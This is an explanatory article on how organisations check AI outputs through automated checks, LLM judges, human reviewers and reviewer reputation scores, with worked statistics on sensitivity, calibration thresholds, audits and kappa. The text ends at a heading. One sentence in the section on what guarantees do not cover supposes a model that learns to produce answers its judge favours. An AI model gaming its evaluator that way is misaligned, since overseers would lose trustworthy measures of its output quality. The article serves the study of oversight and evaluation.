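# Reputation Scores and Human Review over Automated Checks of AI Output: How Raters' Reliability Is Estimated

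## Automated checks, human review and reputation scores: what each layer does

AI systems produce text, code and labels faster than people can read them, and some of what they produce is wrong. Organisations accountable for the results usually control quality in layers. First, an automated check passes or flags each output. Human reviewers then look at some of the outputs, most often the flagged ones, and decide whether to release them. An organisation with many reviewers may add a reputation score, a running estimate of each reviewer's reliability. It uses the scores to weight reviewers' verdicts or to choose who may review at all.

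That score is hard to estimate because, for most outputs, nobody knows the correct verdict in advance, which is why a person had to review them. The organisation has to estimate how reliable its reviewers are largely from their own verdicts.

### The layers in a working system

Aila Science, a women's health organisation, runs a text-message service for patients treating themselves at home, mainly after an early pregnancy loss. Human operators used to read every message and click on a prepared reply. ZenML's case study *AI-Powered Text Message-Based Healthcare Treatment Management System* (2025) describes the system that replaced this process, which uses two language-model agents. One reads the patient's message and drafts a reply. The other, called the Evaluator, scores the draft on whether it fits what the patient meant, whether it is appropriate and how complicated the situation is. Drafts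 that score below a threshold, typically 75%, go to a human operator, who approves them, changes them or explains in plain words what to fix. The rest go straight to the patient. The developers estimate that the service can now handle about ten times as many patients.

The Evaluator is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade outputs. It scores every draft, but only those with low scores are escalated, or passed to a human operator. A bad reply that scores 80% reaches the patient without anyone having read it. The developers concede that language models are poor at spotting their own errors, and they designed the score to detect complicated cases more than wrong ones.

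ZenML mentions no score for the operators themselves. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, describes a pipeline that has one. It sorts the item names on shop receipts into the categories of a price index, tens of millions of lines a day. Rules screen each name for trigger phrases, a small classifier confirms or rejects the category, and people vote on items to supply the labels that train the classifier. Each person a has a reliability weight r, which the system updates over time, and casts a vote v of +1 for "valid" or −1 for "reject". The verdict is the sign of the weighted sum:

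O = Σ rₐvₐ

If one assessor with weight 0.9 votes "valid" and two others with weights 0.4 and 0.3 vote "reject", then O = 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and the item counts as valid even though most assessors rejected it. A tie goes to a human adjudicator. The outputs here are product codes, but the arithmetic would be the same for chatbot answers. This method was chosen because the operation required one auditable number per assessor. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, also applies all three layers to notes that AI systems help to write.

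| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Where it goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | Every output | Pass or flag | Flagged outputs go to reviewers; the rest go out |
| Human review | Flagged outputs, sometimes a sample of the others | Release, change or block | The verdicts go into each reviewer's record |
| Reputation score | Each reviewer's past verdicts | A weight or an access right | Back to human review, where it governs the next verdicts |

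In some systems, a person reviews every case. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system called g-AMIE, which interviews patients but must not give them individual medical advice. A guardrail agent screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice, up to three times. After the interview, a physician reads the drafted notes and the proposed diagnosis, edits them and authorises the message to the patient. This review takes the physician about 60% as long as a full text consultation.

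### Terms

- A rater is any person or model that gives a verdict on an output. Aila's operators are raters, and so is the Evaluator. A reviewer is a human rater whose verdict settles what happens to the output.
- Sensitivity is the share of defective outputs that a check or rater flags. A check that flags 90 out of 100 wrong dosage instructions has a sensitivity of 90%.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that a check or rater passes. If the same check passes 95 out of 100 correct instructions, its specificity is 95%.
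- Reliability is consistency across raters, occasions or repeated trials. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable, to take the example in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems.
- Validity is whether ratings measure the intended quality. Reviewers who all give long answers high marks may agree perfectly and still be measuring length.
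- Two raters' errors are independent when a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Two doctors who learned from the same outdated guideline will tend to miss the same errors.

In measurement, "reliability" means consistency, but engineers use the word differently. A Princeton submission to NIST, the US standards agency, quotes the agency's definition of it as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure". A reviewer who approves the same faulty answer every time is consistent but does not meet this definition.

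Sensitivity and specificity need to be reported together because accuracy alone can hide a check's failure to catch defects. When 5% of outputs are defective, a check that passes everything is right 95% of the time but catches no defects. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by having each of eight models judge the other seven's answers to exam questions with known answers. For each judge, they subtracted the share of wrong answers it accepted from the share of correct answers it accepted. In the terms above, this gap equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and it is zero for a check that passes everything. On the text questions, the judges' accuracy was generally high, but the gap varied much more because several judges that accepted most correct answers also accepted many wrong ones.

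### Ten thousand outputs

If 5% of 10,000 outputs are defective, 500 are bad and 9,500 are good. An automated check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 450 of the bad outputs, misses the other 50, and wrongly flags 475 good ones. Slightly more than half of its 925 flags are false alarms, even though it wrongly flags only one good output in twenty, because good outputs are so much more common.

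The 925 flagged outputs go to reviewers with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The reviewers block 360 of the 450 defective outputs and clear the other 90. Of the 475 good outputs, they clear about 427 and block about 48. The automated check had already missed 50 defective outputs, so 140 are released in total, compared with 50 if the organisation had treated every flag as final.

| Arrangement | Defective outputs released | Good outputs blocked | Outputs people read |
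|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Every flag is final | 50 | 475 | 0 |
| Reviewers decide on flagged outputs | 140 | about 48 | 925 |
| Flags are final and reviewers read the rest | 10 | about 1,378 | 9,075 |

Adding competent reviewers nearly tripled the number of defects that got out, because these reviewers can overturn a flag but cannot raise one. A defect stays blocked only if the check and the reviewer both catch it, so the combined sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. A good output stays blocked only if both get it wrong, which happens for 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of good outputs, so the combined specificity rises to 99.5%.

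Whether human review is worthwhile here depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The reviewers release about 427 good outputs that would otherwise be blocked, along with 90 bad ones, a ratio of 4.75 to 1. If releasing a bad output does more than 4.75 times the harm of blocking a good one, the organisation would do better, on these numbers, without the reviewers. That seems likely for medication advice, but perhaps not for a website's search assistant. The British government's decision record for its GOV.UK Chat assistant, *Output guardrails* (2024), singled out the false positive rate as the one to monitor, because false positives restrict what the service can do, and accepted some misses while the pilot was closed to the public.

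In the third arrangement, reviewers cannot catch the 50 defects that the check missed. The same problem arises when researchers use language models to screen studies for literature reviews. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) prefers a model that includes too many studies to one that excludes too many, because a person will later read the wrongly included ones in full. In Beskorovainyi's tests, the opening rules let through only 75% to 86% of the items that belonged in a category, so later stages could find no more than that share.

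In the last row of the table, reviewers instead read what the check passed, and either layer can block an output. Only 10 defects get out, but reviewers read almost ten times as much, and the two layers block about 1,378 good outputs. Most organisations choose something between the extremes, such as having people read the flagged outputs and a sample of the rest.

All of this multiplication assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are, because some defects are harder than others for everybody to spot. The defects the check flagged will tend to be the easy ones, so reviewers may clear fewer than 90 of them. The 50 it missed will tend to be hard, so reviewers who read the passed outputs may catch far fewer than the expected 40. Shared blind spots therefore do the most harm when the second layer is meant to catch what the first missed. McGee, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-focused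 development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women*, had shared blind spots in mind when they built their automated check, the Critic, on a different underlying model from the chatbot's.

### Where the error rates come from

The 90%, 95% and other figures in the example above are invented. Measured rates vary so much that an organisation cannot rely on those from another system, and sometimes not even on those from its own tests. McGee and colleagues' Critic caught 95.76% of the problematic replies in synthetic test cases, and 84.16% of its flags were correct. After release to a small group of app users, it missed some inaccurate or potentially unsafe replies that clinicians then found, and the team concluded that it could not rely on the Critic alone to decide what people should read. The clinicians judged 47 of 5,195 real dialogues (0.90%) inaccurate. Defects that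 rare would have lowered the share of correct flags anyway. If 0.9% of outputs were defective, only about one in seven flags from the check in the example would be correct.

Off-the-shelf checks can catch far fewer defects than the check in the example. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers on AI responses about finance, medicine and law, with each classifier set to flag 1% of harmless responses. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, caught 48.1% of the harmful responses, and its predecessor caught 14.0%. At Llama Guard 3's rates, the check in the example would miss about 260 defects instead of 50, though it would wrongly flag only 95 good outputs.

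Human reviewers vary at least as much. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. Nine in ten called the drafts trustworthy. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. If the reviewers in the running example also missed two thirds of the errors, they would clear 300 of the 450 flagged defects, and 350 defects in total would go out. A flag might well make reviewers more careful than these physicians, who had not been warned about particular drafts, but that effect would also need to be measured.

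In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the passage, but the least experienced left it in. One error is far too little evidence to rank the six physicians, but it shows why an average across reviewers may not describe any individual reviewer.

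Reviewers can also make good output worse. In the g-AMIE trial, which used actors as patients, independent physicians compared the system's diagnoses before and after the overseeing physician's edits. The edits improved diagnostic quality in under 7% of the 60 scenarios and lowered it in 21.7%. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the results probably understate what clinicians can do, because the set-up was unfamiliar. Even so, human reviewers can both miss defects and spoil good outputs, so the value of human review depends on error rates that have to be measured.

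Counting interventions is not enough to measure reviewers' sensitivity and specificity. In a follow-up, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), physicians watched 100 conversations between real patients and AMIE and never had to stop one for safety. That is good news about the chatbot, but it can't be used to estimate the physicians' sensitivity, because there was no known hazard for them to catch or miss. The answer key can also be wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tests LLM judges on answers that may contain an induced false claim, and counts a flag on an answer without that claim as a false alarm. Human adjudicators found that some of these flags were correct because the answer contained a different error, so scoring a judge against the original key would make it look less specific than it is.

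### Scoring the rater and scoring the system

A reputation score estimates how good a rater, whether a person or a model, is at judging outputs. A quality score estimates how good an AI system's outputs are and is calculated from raters' verdicts. *STABLEVAL* (2026) connects the two by weighting each verdict by the rater's estimated reliability to get a probability that each output is correct. It then gives the output partial credit based on that probability. If right answers get 1 and wrong ones get 0, an answer that is 70% likely to be right gets 0.7. The system's score is the average credit over its outputs.

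An error in the raters' scores therefore becomes an error in the system's scores. If a chatbot's approval rate drops from 95% to 90% over a month, the chatbot may have got worse or the reviewers may have got stricter, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which. A model can also both answer questions and judge answers, but a good record at answering doesn't show that it judges well. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) note in *Judge Reliability Harness* that LLM judges can come close to human levels of agreement, but their grades still shift with the wording of the prompt, and they favour long answers and their own model's text.

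Large operations also have little data on each rater. Hippocratic AI, which sells AI agents for healthcare, reports that 6,234 clinicians helped evaluate more than 307,000 of its agents' calls. If each call went to one clinician, each would have reviewed about 49 calls on average. At a defect rate of 5%, only two or three of those would have been defective, far too few to estimate a clinician's sensitivity.

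There are four things to estimate about a rater. Agreement is how often the rater gives the same verdict as others on the same outputs, which can be measured without an answer key. Accuracy is how often the rater is right, measured separately for defective and acceptable outputs. Measuring it requires known answers or a statistical substitute for them. Severity is the rater's tendency to judge the same outputs more harshly than others would. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter separates this general tendency from a rater's disagreements over particular systems. The fourth is change over time, since a reviewer who was accurate and fair in January may be applying a different standard by June.

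## Which outputs people review, and how their verdicts correct the automated check

People review outputs mainly through escalation and random audits. Escalation sends them the outputs that the check is unsure about, or the ones where a mistake would be serious. An audit sends them a random sample, including outputs that the check passed with high confidence. Escalation is meant to stop individual errors. An audit catches few errors, but reviewers can use their verdicts to estimate how many there are and correct the error rates that the check reports.

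### Setting a confidence threshold

A system can accept an LLM judge's verdicts when the judge's confidence is above a set level and escalate the rest, but the accepted verdicts may match people's choices less often than the confidence implies. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this rule with GPT-4 choosing the better of two chatbot answers. They accepted every verdict with a confidence of at least 85%, but those verdicts matched people's choices at least 85% of the time in only one of 1,000 random splits of the data.

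Their alternative sets the threshold from a calibration set, a few hundred cases that both people and the judge have decided. The organisation picks the highest rate of disagreement with people that it will tolerate, α, and the chance it will accept of that promise failing, δ. With both at 10%, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start at a very strict threshold. Count the calibration cases in which the judge's confidence reaches it, and how many of those verdicts people disagreed with.
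2. Work out the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible. This upper bound is the rate at which so few disagreements would turn up only 10% of the time.
3. If the bound is below 10%, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
4. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

With invented counts, the last few steps might look like this:

| Confidence threshold | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
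|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 9.3% | Passes |
| 0.85 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 10.5% | Fails |

The organisation would use a threshold of 0.90. At 0.85 the observed disagreement rate is still below 10%, but a judge with a true rate above 10% could easily produce 15 disagreements in 200. The fixed order also matters, because someone who tried hundreds of thresholds and kept the most generous one that passed would be more likely to choose one that passed by chance.

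Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration cases and three judges in sequence: the small open model Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. "Escalate" in their title means passing a case to the next model when a judge's confidence is too low. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. The share of cases that get a verdict is called coverage. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, coverage was 55.7% and the system met the target in 90.8% of splits. On the chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, coverage was 63.2% and the system met the target in 91.0% of splits. If people judged the undecided summary pairs, they would read 4,430 out of every 10,000, almost five times as many as the reviewers in the running example. The three judges are old, and better ones should leave fewer cases for people.

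A poor confidence score requires a stricter threshold, which lowers coverage but doesn't break the guarantee. Jung and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's own probability with "simulated annotators". They showed the judge a few past choices by one person, had it predict that person's next choice, repeated this for five people and averaged the results. On one benchmark, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy fell from 21.7 percentage points to 9.5. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trained a separate confidence estimator for the same cascade, which then met its guarantees more often on all four datasets tested.

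Judges that compare two answers also tend to favour one position, such as the first. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) deals with this by asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and averaging the two probabilities. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 15% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so the case counts as highly uncertain, although the result from either order alone would have suggested high confidence.

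SCOPE also has a looser rule for the threshold. At an error limit of 10%, each correct accepted verdict adds 0.1 points and each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and a threshold passes if the total for the calibration set is at least one point. The last row of the table would pass, because its 185 correct verdicts add 18.5 points and its 15 wrong ones subtract 13.5. The guarantee is weaker, however, since the error rate stays under the limit on average over many possible calibration sets, whereas Jung and colleagues' limit holds for at least 90% of them. An organisation that calibrates only once may get an unlucky set and end up with an error rate above the limit.

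In the SCOPE experiments, coverage (the share of cases the judge decided) depended heavily on the judge and the task. At the 10% limit, it ranged from 24.6% for a small model on one benchmark to 98.3% for a larger model on another. Coverage also fell steeply as the limit tightened. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the harder benchmark, it dropped from 54.3% at the 10% limit to 7.2% at 5%.

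A single threshold stops working well with more than two candidates, because the judge has to spread its probability over all of them and high confidence no longer reliably means high agreement with people. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, split the decision in two. They first use the calibration set to find how long a shortlist must be to contain people's favourite 90% of the time. The judge then picks one answer from the shortlist, but only if its lead over the runner-up clears a second threshold, set so that 90% of picks are right when the favourite is on the list. The combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With ten candidates and the strongest judge, this method decided 64% to 72% of cases and met the target in at least 95% of splits. A single threshold decided 50% to 58% of cases and met the target in 72% to 79% of splits.

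### What the guarantee does not cover

All these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested what happens when they differ by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and the target was still met in over 90% of runs. A new prompt, a new topic or a model that has learned to produce answers the judge favours could cause more failures. Li and colleagues' method also requires that the shortlist be more likely to contain the favourite when the lead over the runner-up is bigger. They checked this on their data but can't prove it in general.

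For an organisation deciding what to release, the bigger problem is that agreement with people is the wrong target when defects are rare. If 5% of outputs are defective, a check that passes everything would meet a promise of 90% agreement at full coverage without catching any defects. This problem doesn't show up in the benchmarks above because the task there is to pick the better answer, and neither position is correct nearly all the time. A release check needs a separate limit, far below 10%, on the share of passed outputs that are defective. In the running example, that share is only 0.55%. Certifying even a 1% limit with 90% confidence would require 230 passed calibration cases with no defects.

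Escalation also misses confident errors, because it only picks up cases where confidence is low. A judge may lack a fact without detecting the gap. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, call such failures silent. Their system judges factual answers as right or wrong, and when its confidence is low, it searches the web and judges again before flagging the case for human review. This helps with gaps the judge can detect. But with an error limit of 20%, one judge accepted about 45% of its verdicts on trivia questions without searching, so neither a search nor a reviewer could catch any mistakes among them.

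One measure of how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%. In the SCOPE experiments, the two-order score reached 69% to 82%, while confidence that the judges stated as a number reached 45% to 50%. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), every LLM judge tested on prose without a reference answer was close to chance and still confident.

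Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, found that sending a GPT-5.6 model's least confident predictions to people for review would have worked no better than choosing predictions at random. The model read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and predicted how often each side would come up. When the description contained no information, the model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100. When the description said little more than that the die was weighted, confidence fell to 0.4, though the predictions were just as far off. With a detailed description, the predictions were almost exact, but confidence was only 15.

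It makes sense to have a person review every output in a high-stakes category, however confident the automated check is. If a review costs $2 and a released error costs $200, reviewing saves money whenever the chance of an error is above 1%, assuming the reviewer would catch it. If the error costs $20,000, the break-even point is 0.01%. The two-order confidence score in SCOPE was off by 6 to 17 percentage points on average, so it is too imprecise to distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 1% risk. A health service would do better to have a person read every message that mentions a dose than to rely on such a score.

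### Random audits

A random audit selects outputs regardless of the check's confidence, so it can catch errors made with high confidence. But it finds very few of them. The check in the running example passed 9,075 outputs, 50 of them defective. An audit of 200 of these would contain 1.1 defective outputs on average, and about one time in three it would contain none.

Each defect that the auditors do find stands for about 45 in the whole pile, since they read one output in 45. The organisation knows from the flagged outputs that the check caught 450 defects, so it can estimate the check's sensitivity by adding the missed ones. The answer depends a great deal on luck, even if the auditors never make a mistake:

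| Defects found in the audit | Chance of this result | Implied missed defects | Implied sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 45 | 91% |
| 2 | 20% | 91 | 83% |
| 3 or more | 10% | 136 or more | 77% or less |

The true sensitivity is 90%. An audit that finds no defects is weak evidence that none exist, because at the usual 95% confidence level the defect rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 135 missed defects. Auditors would need to read about 530 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 missed defects. They would need to read about 1,800 to find ten, which would still give only a rough estimate.

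Auditors also miss defects. If they catch 80% of them, like the reviewers in the example, the chance that they find none in 200 outputs rises from 33% to 41%. That chance may rise further if auditors can see that the check passed the output, since people tend to defer to a machine's verdict.

Verdicts from escalated cases can't replace the audit. Reviewers in the example would find that 49% of flagged outputs are defective, which helps judge the flags but gives no information about the outputs they never saw.

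### Correcting the check's defect rate

The check flags 9.25% of outputs, nearly twice the true defect rate of 5%. If its sensitivity and specificity are known, the organisation can work back from one to the other. Flags come from two sources, defective outputs that the check catches and good ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × defect rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − defect rate)

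Solving for the defect rate gives:

defect rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the running example, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%.

The formula goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. That paper treats a correct answer as the positive class, so its "sensitivity" is the specificity defined above, and its "specificity" is the sensitivity. Mixing up the two when using its formula gives a wrong answer. Under this convention, the running example has 90.75% of outputs judged correct and a corrected accuracy of 95%.

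Without the correction, a judge's errors can make the score too high or too low. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its score for a system is too high when the system's true accuracy is below 75%, and too low when it is above. The scores of two systems with different accuracies will therefore be closer together than their true accuracies are.

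When defects are rare, the corrected figure depends heavily on the specificity entered. If someone enters 93% instead of 95%, the formula returns 2.7%, about half the true rate. At 90% it returns a negative number. Entering a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% causes a much smaller error, giving 5.7%. Specificity matters more because good outputs outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so a small change in the share of good outputs wrongly flagged greatly changes the number of flags.

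The organisation has to estimate both rates from a calibration set, and Lee and colleagues show how that uncertainty carries over. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected defect rate d is:

[ f(1 − f)/n + d² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − d)² × c(1 − c)/m₂ ] / (s + c − 1)²

Here f is the flagged share among n outputs, s is sensitivity measured on m₁ defective outputs, and c is specificity measured on m₂ acceptable ones. With 100 of each, the estimate in the running example is 5% plus or minus 4.8 percentage points, which is almost useless. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the third term. Using 20 defective and 180 acceptable outputs instead would cut the margin to 3.7 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to split the rest.

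The defective outputs in the calibration set can't be drawn only from those the check flagged, because its measured sensitivity would then be 100%. Reviewers would have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 100 defective ones.

Lee and colleagues also found that the same human effort is often better spent reviewing a random sample and ignoring the judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before the corrected judge gives the more precise estimate, even when half of all outputs are defective, which is the most favourable case for the judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. In the running example, a random sample of 200 gives a margin of 3.0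 points, which is narrower than the margin from either calibration set of the same size.

The correction is most useful for tracking a system over time, since one calibration set can be used for many months. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased when the defect rate changes, as long as the check still catches the same share of defects and wrongly flags the same share of good outputs. Several rival methods become biased under the same conditions. But if a new model makes fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, the check will catch a smaller share of defects and the correction will be wrong, which the share of flagged outputs won't reveal.

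### How many outputs people need to review

A plain random sample ignores the automated check's scores, while the correction uses human verdicts only to measure the check. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, combines the two approaches in a two-stage design. An LLM judge scores every output, and people rate a random subsample. The estimate is the defect rate that the judge's scores predict for all outputs, plus the average difference in the subsample (human verdict minus prediction). If the predicted rate is 5.5% and people find half a percentage point fewer defects than predicted in the subsample, the estimate is 5.0%.

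A bad judge can't bias this estimate, because the subsample is random and the gap corrects whatever the judge gets wrong on average. It can only make the estimate less precise. The number of human reviews therefore depends on how well the judge's scores predict human ratings, measured by R², which is 0 if they don't help at all and 1 if they predict perfectly. Suppose a study without a judge would need n* human ratings. With N judge scores, the variance formula in Kim's paper gives the number of human ratings as:

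n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In Kim's example, an investigator needs the precision of 200 human ratings and has a judge with an R² of 0.70. With 2,000 judge scores, 65 human ratings are enough. More judge scores hardly help after that, because the number of human ratings needed can never fall below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60. With an R² of 0.1, a study that needs 100 human ratings would still need at least 90, however many outputs the judge scored.

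The check in the running example has an R² of 0.41, lower than its sensitivity and specificity might suggest, because half of its flags are false alarms. If the check runs on all 10,000 outputs, about 120 human reviews would give as precise an estimate as 200 would without it. The table compares the results of 200 human verdicts under each method.

| Use of 200 human verdicts | Margin around the 5% estimate |
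|---|---|
| Calibrate on 100 defective and 100 acceptable outputs, then correct | ±4.8 points |
| Calibrate on 20 defective and 180 acceptable outputs, then correct | ±3.7 points |
| Review a random sample and ignore the check | ±3.0 points |
| Review a random sample and combine it with the check's verdicts | ±2.3 points |

A judge that lets many wrong answers through adds much less. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) evaluated systems that look up documents before answering a question. They began with 200 outputs that had human-standard labels, then added as many as 5,000 that only GPT-4o-mini had judged. For one system, this judge accepted 43% of the wrong answers, and its verdicts gave a success rate of 57% when the true rate was about 30%. The paper calls these errors false positives because "success" is its positive class, but in the terms above they are missed defects.

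The 5,000 extra verdicts narrowed the interval around the success rate only from 12.5 percentage points to 11.5. A second measure was whether the system answered correctly when it had found the right documents and declined when it hadn't. Its interval narrowed from 9.4 points to 8.0. The average error of both estimates barely changed. Kim's formula predicts a similar result. The judge's error rates imply an R² of about 0.17, which should narrow the first interval by about 9%, and it narrowed by 8%. GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by current standards, but the calculation applies to any judge, and an organisation can do it after a small pilot, before paying for thousands of verdicts.

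But if the pilot overestimates R², the study will have too few human ratings and a wider margin than planned. R² can also vary within one task. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLM judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In that case, people should review more of the outputs where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Kim gives an example with 1,000 outputs in two equal groups, where the judge's R² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Reviewing 33 outputs from the first group and 61 from the second gives the same precision as 200 human ratings. Reviewing 150 and 45 instead takes about twice as many reviews and gives no more precision. However, the best split saves few reviews compared with sampling both groups at the same rate. The saving is at most 12.9% in Kim's comparisons, and barely 2%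 when the groups differ only moderately. Uneven sampling is valid as long as the organisation records each output's chance of selection and weights the verdicts accordingly.

### Choosing which outputs experts label

Random sampling is an inefficient way to improve the judge's predictions, so the usual alternative is to label the outputs with the most uncertain verdicts. This mixes up two kinds of uncertainty. A verdict may be uncertain because the judge can't yet predict what experts would say, which more labels would fix, or because the experts themselves disagree, which more labels would only confirm. Jung and colleagues found signs of the second kind in the cases their system left undecided, where an average of 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% in the cases it decided.

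Lail's method separates uncertainty due to lack of information from uncertainty due to disagreement among experts. It treats the judge's prediction of how experts would vote as if it were a handful of labels, then adds the real labels collected so far. The first kind of uncertainty is high when an output has few labels, while an output with many evenly split labels has mostly the second kind. Lail tested the method on 3,113 sentence pairs that 100 people each had labelled, and sent the top tenth of pairs for more labels. Choosing pairs by the first kind of uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But simply starting with the outputs that had the fewest labels did about as well, because the judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs and label counts provided most of the useful information. This simpler rule seems the better choice until someone tests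 the method on outputs that vary in how familiar they are to the judge.

Sometimes people review outputs only to find out whether the judge is reliable enough to use. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to choose which outputs people label. The method draws 20 random subsets and computes how well the judge agrees with the other models on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to their agreement over all outputs. Compared with labelling a random subset, the method cut the average error in the estimated reliability by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer human labels. On one medical dataset, it saved up to $1,041.67 in expert time.

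Metric Match's gain was smaller for the decision an organisation would face, which is whether the judge's reliability is above a set bar. It beat random selection in about 65% of those comparisons. Unlike random sampling, the method does not guarantee that the estimate is right on average. It assumes that the judge agrees more with people on the subsets where it agrees more with other models, which could be false if those models share the judge's errors.

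## Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. When most outputs are acceptable, two raters can reach a high figure just by passing nearly everything. Suppose reviewers A and B read the same 100 outputs:

| | B passes | B flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
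| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raters A and B agree on 90% of the outputs. But B flagged only five of the ten that A flagged, so they agree much less about which outputs are defective.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, compares the observed agreement with what two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same pass rate but gave out verdicts at random. Here, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of outputs and both would flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa measures how far the raters get from chance towards perfect agreement:

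κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) give the example of two raters who both use one label 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

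Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In one test in *ragR* (2026), one person accepted all 30 statements and another accepted 29. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 97%. The test had too few rejections to measure whether the two people could agree on one, so the low kappa doesn't mean that they judged badly.

Kappa therefore depends on the outputs as well as the raters. The reviewers in the running example have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If two of them make independent errors, their agreement varies with the share of defective outputs they read:

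| Outputs the two reviewers read | Defective | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the automated check flagged | 49% | 75% | 51% | 0.50 |
| A random sample of all outputs | 5% | 81% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Those the automated check passed | 0.55% | 82% | 81% | 0.03 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, so an organisation that compared kappa from its audits with kappa from its escalated cases would wrongly conclude that its auditors were much worse.

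This is also a reason not to take verbal labels for kappa too seriously. On the common Landis–Koch scale, the same two reviewers would have "moderate" agreement in the first row and "slight" agreement in the other two. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement, while other researchers accept much lower values. These cut-offs are conventions, and none accounts for how much harm a disagreement could do.

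An overall label such as "moderate" can also hide low agreement on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges on chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. One judge, Kimi, had moderate overall agreement with the human consensus (kappa of 0.56), but its kappa was only 0.34 on one of the seven safety criteria.

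### Raw and corrected agreement for 21 judges

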